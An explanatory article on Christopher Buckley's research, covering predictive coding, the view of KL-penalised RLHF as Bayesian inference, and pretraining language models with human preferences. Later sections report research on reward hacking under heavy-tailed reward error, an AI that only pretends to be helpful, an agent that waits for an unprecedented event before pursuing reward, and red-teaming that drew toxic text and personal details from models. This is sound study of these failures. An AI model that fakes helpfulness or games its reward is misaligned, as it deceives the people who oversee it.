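# Christopher L. Buckley on Alignment as Bayesian Inference and Pretraining with Human Preferences

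## Buckley's career and the idea of inference behind his work

Christopher L. Buckley is Professor of Neural Computation at the University of Sussex. Most of his research concerns active inference, the theory that perception and action are both approximate Bayesian inference. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, he is known mainly as a coauthor of two papers about language models, which assign probabilities to sequences of text and write by sampling from them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a standard way of fine-tuning these models is a form of Bayesian inference. The second paper, written with a larger group in 2023, brought human preferences into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text.

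A piece of mathematics and a doctoral student connect the theory of brains and robots to chatbots, though the connection is not obvious.

According to the Buckley Lab's *the research team* page, Buckley graduated in physics from Edinburgh in 2000, took an MSc in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at Sussex, and then worked in the computer games industry for several years. He completed a doctorate in cognitive robotics at Southampton in 2008 and held a postdoctoral post at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Tokyo. He returned to Sussex as a lecturer in 2014 and became professor in 2022. His former student Manuel Baltieri records that by 2023 he was also Director of Machine Learning at VERSES AI, a Canadian company. VERSES AI (2026) announced in June 2026 that it would end its AI research, so his most likely post as of late 2026 is the Sussex professorship, which is listed on the University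 of Sussex's undated *People* page.

The doctoral student is Tomek Korbak, first author of both language-model papers. Buckley supervised him at Sussex with Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who works on consciousness. Korbak's interests there ranged from active inference to generative models that a user can steer, and at the research organisation FAR.AI he worked with Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman on aligning language models with human preferences. The knowledge of language models probably came mainly from Korbak and Perez, while the Sussex group probably shared the habit of treating control as a problem of probability.

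Baltieri was formally Buckley's student too, with Thomas Nowotny as the other supervisor. He finished in 2019 with a thesis connecting active inference to control theory, moved to RIKEN, and later became chief researcher at the company Araya. He and Buckley reinterpreted PID control, a feedback rule common in industrial controllers, as active inference with a linear model. A third doctoral student, Innocenti (2025), names Buckley as his main supervisor and Seth as his second in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*. He has since moved to Oxford. Alexander Tschantz wrote *Scaling Active Inference* (2020) with Baltieri, Seth and Buckley. Tschantz and Beren Millidge also co-wrote a paper with Buckley about how neural networks learn, discussed below.

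### Approximate inference

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution over some hidden state s before the evidence is in. An observation o arrives, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

The numerator of the fraction is usually easy to compute. The denominator, p(o), is the difficult part because it is a sum over every state that could have produced the observation. The sum is quick to compute for two diseases and one blood test, but nobody can compute it for every possible arrangement of a room or every possible paragraph of English.

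Variational inference gets round the sum by changing the problem. Instead of computing the posterior, one picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member q that lies closest to it. "Closest" needs a measure, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a language model gives two continuations of a sentence equal chances, and a retrained version gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, unlike an everyday distance.

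One obstacle remains: nobody can measure how far q is from a posterior that nobody can compute. The variational free energy removes it.

F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ] = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

E_q means an average over states drawn from q. The first expression contains only known quantities, the guess q and the joint probability p(o, s), which is the prior times the likelihood. The second expression shows why minimising F is useful. Its last term, −ln p(o), measures how surprising the observation is under the model and does not depend on q, so any change of q that lowers F lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Since that divergence is never negative, F can never fall below the surprise. Machine-learning researchers often maximise −F instead, which they call the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

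So far only the guess has changed. If the model's parameters can change too, the surprise term changes with them, and minimising F becomes learning. In active inference, an agent can also act to change what it observes, and it scores plans using a related quantity, the expected free energy.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of fine-tuning language models, people judge samples of a model's output, and developers use those judgements to train a reward model, which scores how desirable a text is. They then fine-tune the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and Perez showed that optimising this penalised objective is variational inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

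### Predictive coding

Buckley's group has worked longest with free energy in predictive coding, a quite different setting. Predictive coding began as a theory of the retina, grew into a general account of the brain, and more recently became a method for training neural networks. Innocenti traces its use in training to two tutorials, one of them a 2017 review of the mathematics by Buckley, Seth and two colleagues. Innocenti recommends the method on biological grounds and because it might save energy, and nobody in this line of work presents it as a safety technique.

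The smallest case has a single hidden number. Before looking, the agent believes that the number is around 0, with variance 1. A sensor with noise of variance 1 then reads 2. If the guess is a single value z instead of a whole distribution, the free energy reduces, apart from constants, to two squared prediction errors:

½(2 − z)² + ½z²

The first term penalises disagreement with the sensor, and the second penalises disagreement with the prior. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2 − z = z, so z = 1, halfway between the sensor reading and the prior mean. If the sensor were noisier, with a variance of 4, the first term would count for a quarter as much and z would be 0.4.

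The exact posterior for the original sensor is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance ½. The single-value guess finds the mean but leaves out the uncertainty. Letting q be a full bell curve shows the two parts of F separately. If q stays at the prior, F is about 3.42, and if q equals the posterior, F is about 2.27. The difference of 1.15 is the KL divergence of the prior from the posterior. The remaining 2.27 is the surprise of reading a 2, which a better guess cannot reduce.

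A predictive coding network stacks this arrangement in layers. Write z_ℓ for the activities of layer ℓ, W_ℓ for the weights leading into it and φ for a simple nonlinear function. The energy is then the sum, over layers, of

½ ‖ z_ℓ − φ(W_ℓ z_{ℓ−1}) ‖²

Each layer's activity should match the previous layer's prediction. Training fixes the first layer to an input, such as an image, and the last layer to the correct answer. The layers in between usually start from an ordinary forward pass. During the settling phase, the weights stay fixed while the activities move downhill on the energy until the errors balance, as z did above. The weights then take one step downhill on the same energy, and the cycle repeats with new data. Updating a weight requires only the error on one side of its connection and the activity on the other.

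Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, runs the input forward once, measures the error at the output, and carries that error back one layer at a time, with no settling phase. Each weight's update depends on everything downstream of it, so the computer must process the layers in order and keep a record of the forward pass in memory. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this.

Backpropagation and predictive coding can raise the same weights in different proportions, as a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output shows. Let the input be 1, both weights 1 and the target 2. The forward pass gives 1 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output, an error of 1, and backpropagation raises the two weights equally. In predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at 1.5, halfway between the 1 predicted from the input and the 2 needed to match the target. This leaves an error of 0.5 at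 each layer. The first weight's update is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, a ratio of 2 to 3.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argued in *Predictive coding approximates backprop along arbitrary computation graphs* (2022) that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation. A computation graph is a calculation broken into elementary differentiable steps, and practically every modern network is one. Earlier work by James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz covered fully connected networks, under a particular weighting of input against output. Innocenti recounts that the 2022 paper extended the approximation to arbitrary graphs, including convolutional and recurrent networks.

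The reason lies in what settling does to the errors. Let ε_ℓ be the error at layer ℓ, and J_{ℓ+1} the matrix of slopes that says how the next layer's prediction responds to a small change in this one. At equilibrium

ε_ℓ = J_{ℓ+1}ᵀ ε_{ℓ+1}

and backpropagation uses the same rule to carry its error backwards. The catch is that the activities have moved, so predictive coding evaluates the errors and slopes at different points. The match therefore rests on two assumptions. The predictions and their slopes must stay frozen at their forward-pass values while the errors settle, and the settling must run to equilibrium. In the small chain, freezing keeps the output error at 1, the hidden error rises to 1 as well, and the updates come out at 1 and 1, exactly as in backpropagation.

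Much depends on the first assumption, which requires each unit to keep its original prediction while its activity drifts away from it. It is not obvious that a neuron can do this, so anyone who wants predictive coding because it resembles the brain may be reluctant to accept the assumption.

### Depth, and what still limits the method

Innocenti's thesis mostly concerns the ordinary version, with nothing frozen. For linear networks, he found that the settled energy is exactly the usual squared-error loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights. In the chain above, the loss is ½ and the factor is 2, which gives the settled energy of ¼. Dividing by this factor changes the loss landscape so that flat regions where backpropagation stalls are easier to leave. In networks of up to ten layers, he saw faster learning when training started near such a region and took small steps. Practitioners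 do not normally start there, though, and they have other ways to escape.

Standard predictive coding networks become very hard to train beyond about ten layers. Innocenti traced this to two faults. First, the energy becomes badly conditioned as the network grows, like a long valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. The steep sides force small steps, so progress along the floor is slow. Bad conditioning also means that the gradient can be tiny far from equilibrium, although a tiny gradient is the usual sign that a network has settled. Second, signals in the initial forward pass vanish or explode as they go through the layers.

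His remedy, μPC, applies scaling factors from work on backpropagation to networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. It repairs only the second fault, but that was enough to train fully connected networks of up to 128 layers on small-image tasks, with as many settling steps as hidden layers. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST (handwritten digits) after five passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) in fewer than fifteen. On CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of objects), the networks trained stably but scored far below the state of the art, which Innocenti attributes to their fully connected design. Learning rates tuned on an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers, which avoids much of the computation needed to tune deep networks.

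This is a solid engineering result, since to Innocenti's knowledge nobody had trained networks that deep with a local rule before. The experiments show that the method no longer fails in deep networks, but they don't show whether the added depth helps, because shallow networks also do well on MNIST.

In a follow-up, *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved that in linear networks with skip connections and suitable scaling, the settled gradients approach those of backpropagation as width grows relative to depth, without any freezing. The relative error is proportional to depth divided by width. They also found nearly perfect agreement in nonlinear networks, including convolutional networks on the large ImageNet collection and a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on text from Shakespeare.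 These runs lasted only 100 training steps, and the deepest models needed up to 100,000 settling steps to reach equilibrium.

Where predictive coding scales stably, it computes roughly what backpropagation does but uses more computing resources. The one regime in which it has learned faster becomes unstable as networks grow wider and deeper. Innocenti and colleagues do not rule out another scaling that is both stable and different from backpropagation, but nobody has found one.

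The main drawback is still the computation that settling requires. In his thesis, Innocenti estimated that settling takes about a hundred times as much computation as backpropagation's single forward pass in networks of more than 100 layers. His short answer to whether the method offers practical benefits on ordinary graphics processors was "no". The 2026 paper cites a more favorable estimate, that the two methods run about equally fast when the number of settling steps equals the network's depth. This presumably depends on all layers updating at once.

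Special hardware might change how predictive coding compares with backpropagation in speed. In *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*, Oh (2026) proposes a chip with one physical core for every neuron, on which an update for layers of width n takes a number of clock cycles proportional to n. Oh compares this with processing all n² connections one after another, which no graphics processor does, and tests learning only with a Python model fitting five small functions.

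Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) provide better evidence for local learning, using a different design, in *Local learning is all you need*. They trained a stack of networks on video, with each level predicting its own future input and no error signal passing between levels. They compared the networks' internal responses with brain scans of people looking at 515 images. Their main version beat two established vision models in 7 of 14 comparisons and lost none. But the established models won 21 of 28 comparisons against the two versions closest to classic predictive coding, in which each level subtracts the prediction from its input.

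## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

By 2022, developers using RLHF routinely penalised a fine-tuned model for its KL divergence from the original, but Korbak and Perez thought few people understood why. With Buckley, they derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. They also concluded, more contentiously, that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

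### Distribution collapse

Let π(x) be the probability that a model writes the complete text x, and r(x) the reward for that text. Plain reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, E_π[r(x)]. This average is highest only when every text the model writes has the highest possible reward, so if just one text has that reward, the best model writes it every time. Korbak and Perez call this distribution collapse.

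Better exploration does not prevent collapse, because a perfect search would only find the collapsed model more reliably. Nor does a reward r that measures exactly what people want, because the second-best text still scores slightly lower than the best, so any probability left on it lowers the average. When several texts tie for the top score, a model that repeats one of them scores as well as one that produces them all, as Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

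Korbak and Perez cite cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where reward training made models less fluent and more repetitive. They grant that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

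### The posterior behind the penalty

Write π₀ for the original model. RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one average:

J(π) = −β E_π[ ln π(x) − ln( π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ]

The product π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π∗(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

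Substituting Z π∗(x) for the product gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗)

Since β ln Z does not depend on π, maximising J minimises the divergence from π∗, and the best possible model is π∗ itself. In the main text, Korbak and Perez write that J is "proportional" to −KL(π ‖ π∗), which leaves out the added constant. This changes the value of J but not which model is best. With β = 1, −J is the variational free energy, and ln Z takes the place of the log-probability of the observation.

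Reading π∗ as a posterior requires an observation to condition on. Korbak and Perez take one from control as inference, which treats choosing an action as inferring which actions are probable, given that the agent behaves optimally. They define an event O, "this text is optimal", and set its probability given x to exp(r(x)/β), where rewards are at most zero so that no probability exceeds 1. Conditioning the prior π₀ on O by Bayes' rule then gives π∗.

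Suppose there are three possible texts, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of −2, −1 and 0, so the most probable text has the lowest reward. The table compares the posterior with the unchanged model and with a model that always produces the third text.

| β | Posterior | J at the posterior | J if unchanged | J if collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000, 0.0001, 0.9999 | −0.161 | −1.300 | −0.161 |
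| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | −0.973 | −1.300 | −1.609 |
| 10 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 | −1.269 | −1.300 | −16.094 |

At β = 1, the collapsed model gets the full reward of 0 but incurs a penalty of ln 5, about 1.609, so it does worse than a model with no fine-tuning. At β = 10, the posterior barely differs from the prior, while at β = 0.1 it has nearly collapsed. A KL penalty prevents complete collapse at any positive β, but the model can still come very close to it when β is small.

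### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and Perez consider the main benefit of the Bayesian view to be that it separates modelling, deciding which distribution one wants, from inference, finding a way to sample from it. A developer who wants a chatbot that never curses but otherwise behaves normally could choose the target

π∗(x) = π₀(x) b(x) / Z

where b(x) is 1 if the text contains no curse word and 0 if it does. (The published paper has these two values the wrong way round.) Clean texts keep their relative probabilities, so nothing pushes the model towards a favourite one.

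RLHF approaches such a target by variational inference, changing the model's weights until its distribution is close. Rejection sampling reaches the same target without training. In the three-text example with β = 1, one draws a text from the original model and keeps it with probability exp(r), which is 0.135, 0.368 or 1. The kept texts follow the posterior exactly. A fraction Z of the drafts, about 38%, is kept, so each usable text takes between two and three drafts on average. If the original model's texts rarely meet a requirement, rejection sampling discards too many drafts to be practical, and training makes more sense.

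The separation also helps diagnose failures. A model may behave badly because its target distribution was wrong or because training didn't reach it, and sampling directly from the target can show which.

A widely used method of preference training rests on the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

r(x) = β ln[ π∗(x) / π₀(x) ] + β ln Z

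Rafailov and colleagues assumed, as RLHF developers usually do, that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. In the example, the log-ratios for the third and second texts are 0.973 and −0.027, and their difference is the true reward gap of 1. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method controlled sentiment better than standard RLHF and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. This supports the claim that the target matters independently of the algorithm, although they still introduce their objective as reward maximisation under a KL constraint.

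### Whether reinforcement learning is the wrong framework

Korbak and Perez base their wider conclusion on what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without a divergence makes models degenerate, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. They infer that the divergence explains the success of RLHF, and that "reinforcement learning" is only another way of describing it.

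Their example of a method that works without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in 2021. GDC starts from an explicit target, such as the no-cursing distribution above, and minimises the forward KL, KL(π∗ ‖ π), whereas RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π∗). If the model in the example collapses onto the third text, the reverse KL is 0.64, but the forward KL is infinite because the model never writes two texts that the posterior includes. Korbak and Perez describe GDC's results as comparable with those of RLHF.

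Their argument does not fully support their conclusion. As they acknowledge, one can move the penalty into the reward, giving r(x) + β ln[π₀(x)/π(x)], which makes the objective an expected reward again. This reward is unusual because it changes with the model, but RLHF is commonly implemented this way. GDC also uses techniques from reinforcement learning. The algorithm in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) raises or lowers the probability of samples the model generates, as in a standard policy-gradient update, but with π∗(x)/π(x) − 1 in place of the reward. The identity for J holds for every model, so it is not evidence for one description over the other. The Bayesian description covers more methods and explains the penalty, which is a good reason to use it, but that does not make the reinforcement-learning description false.

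The mathematics was already known, and Korbak and Perez say it comes from control as inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the equivalence a known result in that literature, mathematically the same as the basic proof behind variational inference. Dymetman traces the penalised objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had applied "KL-control" to sequence models by 2017. The 2022 paper's contribution was to explain what the result meant for language models, at a time when RLHF was spreading quickly.

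Some alignment researchers disagreed that diversity is worth preserving. They thought a model should usually converge on the output that looks best, and that anyone who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, since closeness to web text is a crude substitute. They valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Others replied that human feedback may never be good enough to optimise hard, in which case staying near existing data has lasting value. The right approach depends largely on whether developers want a decision-maker or a model of text. For an agent that queries a search engine and acts on the results, choosing the best action each time may be right.

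In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed keeping language models as predictors of text and steering them by conditioning, that is, by asking what would follow given some observation. RLHF might instead turn a predictor into an agent. They argued that a KL penalty would be an effective safeguard against this if the Bayesian result held in practice, because the tuned model would then be the original one updated on evidence. They suggested setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has the desired property, which matches the role of reward in the formula.

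Hubinger and colleagues were not sure that the result holds in practice. Models trained with RLHF lose variety that the posterior would keep. They also did not think the theorem applied when developers limit divergence only by stopping training early, which is common. They noted too that a reward for helpfulness is equally compatible with "a very helpful AI" and with an AI pretending to be helpful. This seems the more serious difficulty for safety, since the posterior fixes how often each text appears but not what kind of process inside the model produces it.

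Korbak and Perez called their account preliminary. They could not explain why average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model throughout RLHF training, as Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The posterior formula partly explains this. When β is large, the reward gain is about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the original model. In the three-text example at β = 10, the gain and σ√(2 KL) are both about 0.062. But the approximation holds only for small updates, and the intermediate models in training need not be posteriors of this form.

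They also conceded that the theory offered little guidance on settings such as β. Dymetman has since supplied some for pass-or-fail rewards. If the original model passes a fraction a of the time and the developer wants a fraction μ, then

1/β = ln[ μ / (1 − μ) ] − ln[ a / (1 − a) ]

A model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. The result of using a given β therefore depends on where the model starts.

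### Bad rewards and weak priors

The quality of a posterior depends on its prior and its evidence, which here is the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) supposed that the reward is a text's true value plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. A model can then give a probability of c/t to texts scoring above some huge number t. This adds about c to its average reward, while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high even if the model is no more useful than the original.

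In Bayesian terms, Z is infinite for every β, so no posterior exists. Korbak and Perez exclude this case by assuming that rewards never exceed zero, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the problem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty leads to better outcomes. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so the failure is more a concern for future rewards than for those models.

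The prior can fail even when it is learned from watching trustworthy people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, considered the case where the original model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is another that fits the past data equally well but predicts a switch to maximising reward after some unprecedented event. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, this second hypothesis is only slightly more complex, so the imitator must give it significant weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward with only a small KL penalty, even if the people would never have acted that way.

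The bound does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data only makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, and does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model against Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The tuned model exploited Mixtral's failure to rule out simple behaviour, with results they judged bad but not catastrophic. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor, so it is uncertain how far it applies to real networks. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a tuned model is safe because it stays near a model of safe people. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

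### Collapse despite the penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, challenged the claim that the penalty preserves diversity. They compared the probabilities of two texts at the optimum:

π∗(x₁) / π∗(x₂) = [ π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂) ] × exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

With β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. If two answers have equal rewards, they keep their relative odds from the original model, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one at any β. Perfect training would then produce a narrow model, because the target is narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally probable at the optimum, and report better quality and diversity in language and chemistry models. They correct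 the 2022 paper's optimism about the penalty by using its own method of examining the target before blaming the algorithm.

Kruszewski and colleagues and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) do blame the algorithm, attributing lost diversity to the reverse KL. It penalises a model heavily for writing text the target excludes, but only mildly for omitting text the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum with either direction of the KL. The disagreement depends partly on whether real language models can represent the target, and Dymetman cites proofs that some cannot, even for simple pass-or-fail tests.

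Dymetman's toy experiment shows what can happen then. It has 27 three-token sequences, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The model sees only the previous token. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one sequence. The same model could have stayed much closer to the full set of valid sequences, but the version that minimised the forward KL produced valid sequences only about 39% of the time, barely above the starting 35%. Dymetman also saw collapse at small β in a model flexible enough to represent the target, so the path training takes also matters.

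Kruszewski and colleagues, continuing the GDC line of work, made the trade-off adjustable with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. They tested it on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. Near the forward end, their model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared, and near the reverse end it was more often right on a single attempt. These results are good evidence that divergence minimisation works beyond GDC's early text-control tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, which removes the pressure to collapse without any KL term. The double dissociation does not include this option of fixing the reward objective itself.

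### Training without the penalty

Several 2025 recipes for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so a constraint suited to RLHF is unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists four more projects that omitted the penalty and two that kept it, all of which did well. Another project, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty held its model so close to the original that scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. This fits a theoretical result in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) that the penalty preserves diversity if the original model is capable but can hold back a weak one.

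These successes are evidence that reward maximisation can be useful without a KL penalty. But it does reduce diversity, as Korbak and Perez predicted. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on checkable answers raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, sometimes below the original model's. This loss of diversity matters less to developers who need one correct answer than to those who want varied prose.

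Researchers who keep the penalty often do so for reasons that aren't Bayesian. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that strength the posterior is almost indistinguishable from a hard filter, so the penalty was probably stabilizing training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one. If every round reached its optimum, n rounds on the same reward would give the same posterior as one round with a penalty n times weaker, which amounts to counting the same evidence n times.

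Many training programs do not optimise the penalised objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) studies how programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, popularised adding the estimate directly to the training loss. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not, because differentiating it ignores how the samples change with the model. With the simplest estimator, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so on average the penalty has no effect. Putting the same estimator into the reward gives the correct gradient. In the paper's experiments, models trained with correct gradients did better, both on the mathematics they were trained on and on other subjects.

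## Human preferences during pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to imitate internet text, including insults and leaked phone numbers. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced human preferences during pretraining, an approach they call pretraining with human feedback (PHF).

Large models tend to retain their training data through later fine-tuning, and this tendency grows with size. Deleting all the undesirable text before training makes models less capable and can make them less robust. Korbak and colleagues therefore wanted to keep that text in the data while teaching the model not to write it.

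Perez had the initial idea. Korbak turned it into an experiment, wrote most of the code and ran most of the training, as Korbak (2024) records in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. Buckley, fifth of the eight authors, gave feedback throughout the project.

### Five training objectives

Ordinary pretraining maximises ln π(x), the log-probability that the model gives to each training document x. The PHF objectives also use a reward R, which scores each segment of a document (a sentence or a line of code) and is at most zero.

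Filtering computes the average of R over each document and drops documents whose average falls below a threshold. The model then trains on the remaining documents several times, so the total amount of training stays the same.

Conditional training puts a "good" token before each segment whose score reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before every other segment. Training then proceeds as usual on the labelled text.

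Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary training objective on good segments. For each token in a bad segment, it instead maximises α ln(1 − π(token)), which raises the combined probability of all the other tokens. The coefficient α sets the weight of this term.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward, so segments with higher reward count for more. Advantage-weighted regression replaces R with R − V, where V is a prediction of the reward that the model learns at the same time. A segment then counts for more when its reward is higher than predicted.

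A model that learned the reward-weighted objective perfectly would give each segment a probability proportional to p(x) exp(R/β), which is the KL-penalised posterior that RLHF targets, with internet text as the prior. But at the settings Korbak and colleagues chose, the reward was only weak evidence against the prior. In their toxicity runs, R lay between −1 and 0 and β was 1, so a certainly toxic sentence still had e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a clean one. Even a perfectly trained model would still have produced plenty of toxic text.

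### From a score to a generated sentence

Suppose a forum post reads, "The bus was late again. Only an idiot would take it." A program splits the post into sentences, and Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments, estimates the probability that each one is toxic. If the estimates are 0.0004 and 0.9, the first sentence gets a "good" token and the second gets a "bad" one, because the cut-off in the toxicity runs was 0.00056.

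The model trains on the whole sequence, including the labels, by predicting each token from those before it. It still learns about grammar and how people argue from the insult, but it learns the insult as an example of text that follows the "bad" label. To generate text, a developer starts a new document with the "good" label and prevents the model from producing either label in its output.

Only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, so a sentence labelled "bad" was often just not among the cleanest. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved capabilities with a negligible loss of alignment.

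In his thesis, Korbak explains the method with Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) = p(good | x) p(x) / p(good)

The prior p(x) is the distribution of internet text, and the scorer gives p(good | x). With a fixed cut-off, that probability is either 1 or 0, so the posterior has the same form as the no-cursing target in fine-tuning. If 5% of sentences are good, each of them becomes 20 times as probable and the rest have probability 0.

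Filtering aims for a similar distribution, but the model learns nothing from the discarded text. The two targets also differ because conditional training labels segments while filtering judges whole documents. In the toxicity runs, the filter discarded documents with an average score above 0.00078. If a document has nine sentences scoring 0.0004 and one scoring 0.9, filtering discards all ten, whereas conditional training labels nine of them good. A document with sentences scoring 0.0005 and 0.0009 passes the filter, although conditional training would label the second sentence bad.

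Training and generation also differ in how much text a "good" token covers. During training it covers one sentence, but in the toxicity and personal-information tests a single "good" token covered a sample of up to 128 tokens. For Python, the model could generate a new "good" token on each line, and a program removed these tokens afterwards.

### What the small models learned

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as names and email addresses, and to write Python that follows the PEP8 style guide. Software scored all the text, despite the name "human feedback". Detoxify, a model trained on online comments, scored toxicity, and the other two tasks used a detector of personal details and a style checker.

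Their misalignment score is the average penalty over 4,096 samples from a model, computed with the same scorers they used in training. A low score could therefore partly mean that a model had learned to produce undesirable text that the scorer doesn't penalize. To measure capabilities, they estimated each model's KL divergence from GPT-3 or, for Python, from a code model, and ran standard language and programming tests.

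Conditional training reduced average toxicity about 13-fold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. In all three tasks, no other PHF method beat it on either misalignment or KL divergence without doing worse on the other. Filtering came first or second on misalignment, but it had the largest capability penalty on personal information and Python. The two regression methods did little better than ordinary training.

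Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that requires some fine-tuning, suggest that conditional training weakened language understanding only slightly. In the toxicity runs, ordinary pretraining averaged 72.1, conditional training 71.4, filtering 71.0 and unlikelihood 68.8. Reward weighting scored 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining. Diversity fell somewhat under conditional training, but it did not collapse under any of the methods.

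But it did worse than filtering on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work. Filtering was also the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

Korbak and colleagues also red-teamed the models. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. Conditional training did up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. For every PHF method, the scores for bad output kept rising over the ten rounds without a clear plateau, so more rounds would probably have provoked worse output.

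Some individual cases are also worse than the averages suggest. Korbak and colleagues published the prompts that drew the most personal information from each model. One of them, a list of five email addresses, drew 0.058 personal details per character from the conditionally trained model, while the strongest prompt listed for the ordinary model drew 0.036. The labels create another weakness, because the models tend to write toxic text after the "bad" token. A company that controls the input can block that token, but anyone with a copy of the weights could use it. Deleting the token before release would make this harder but not impossible.

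### Does starting early help?

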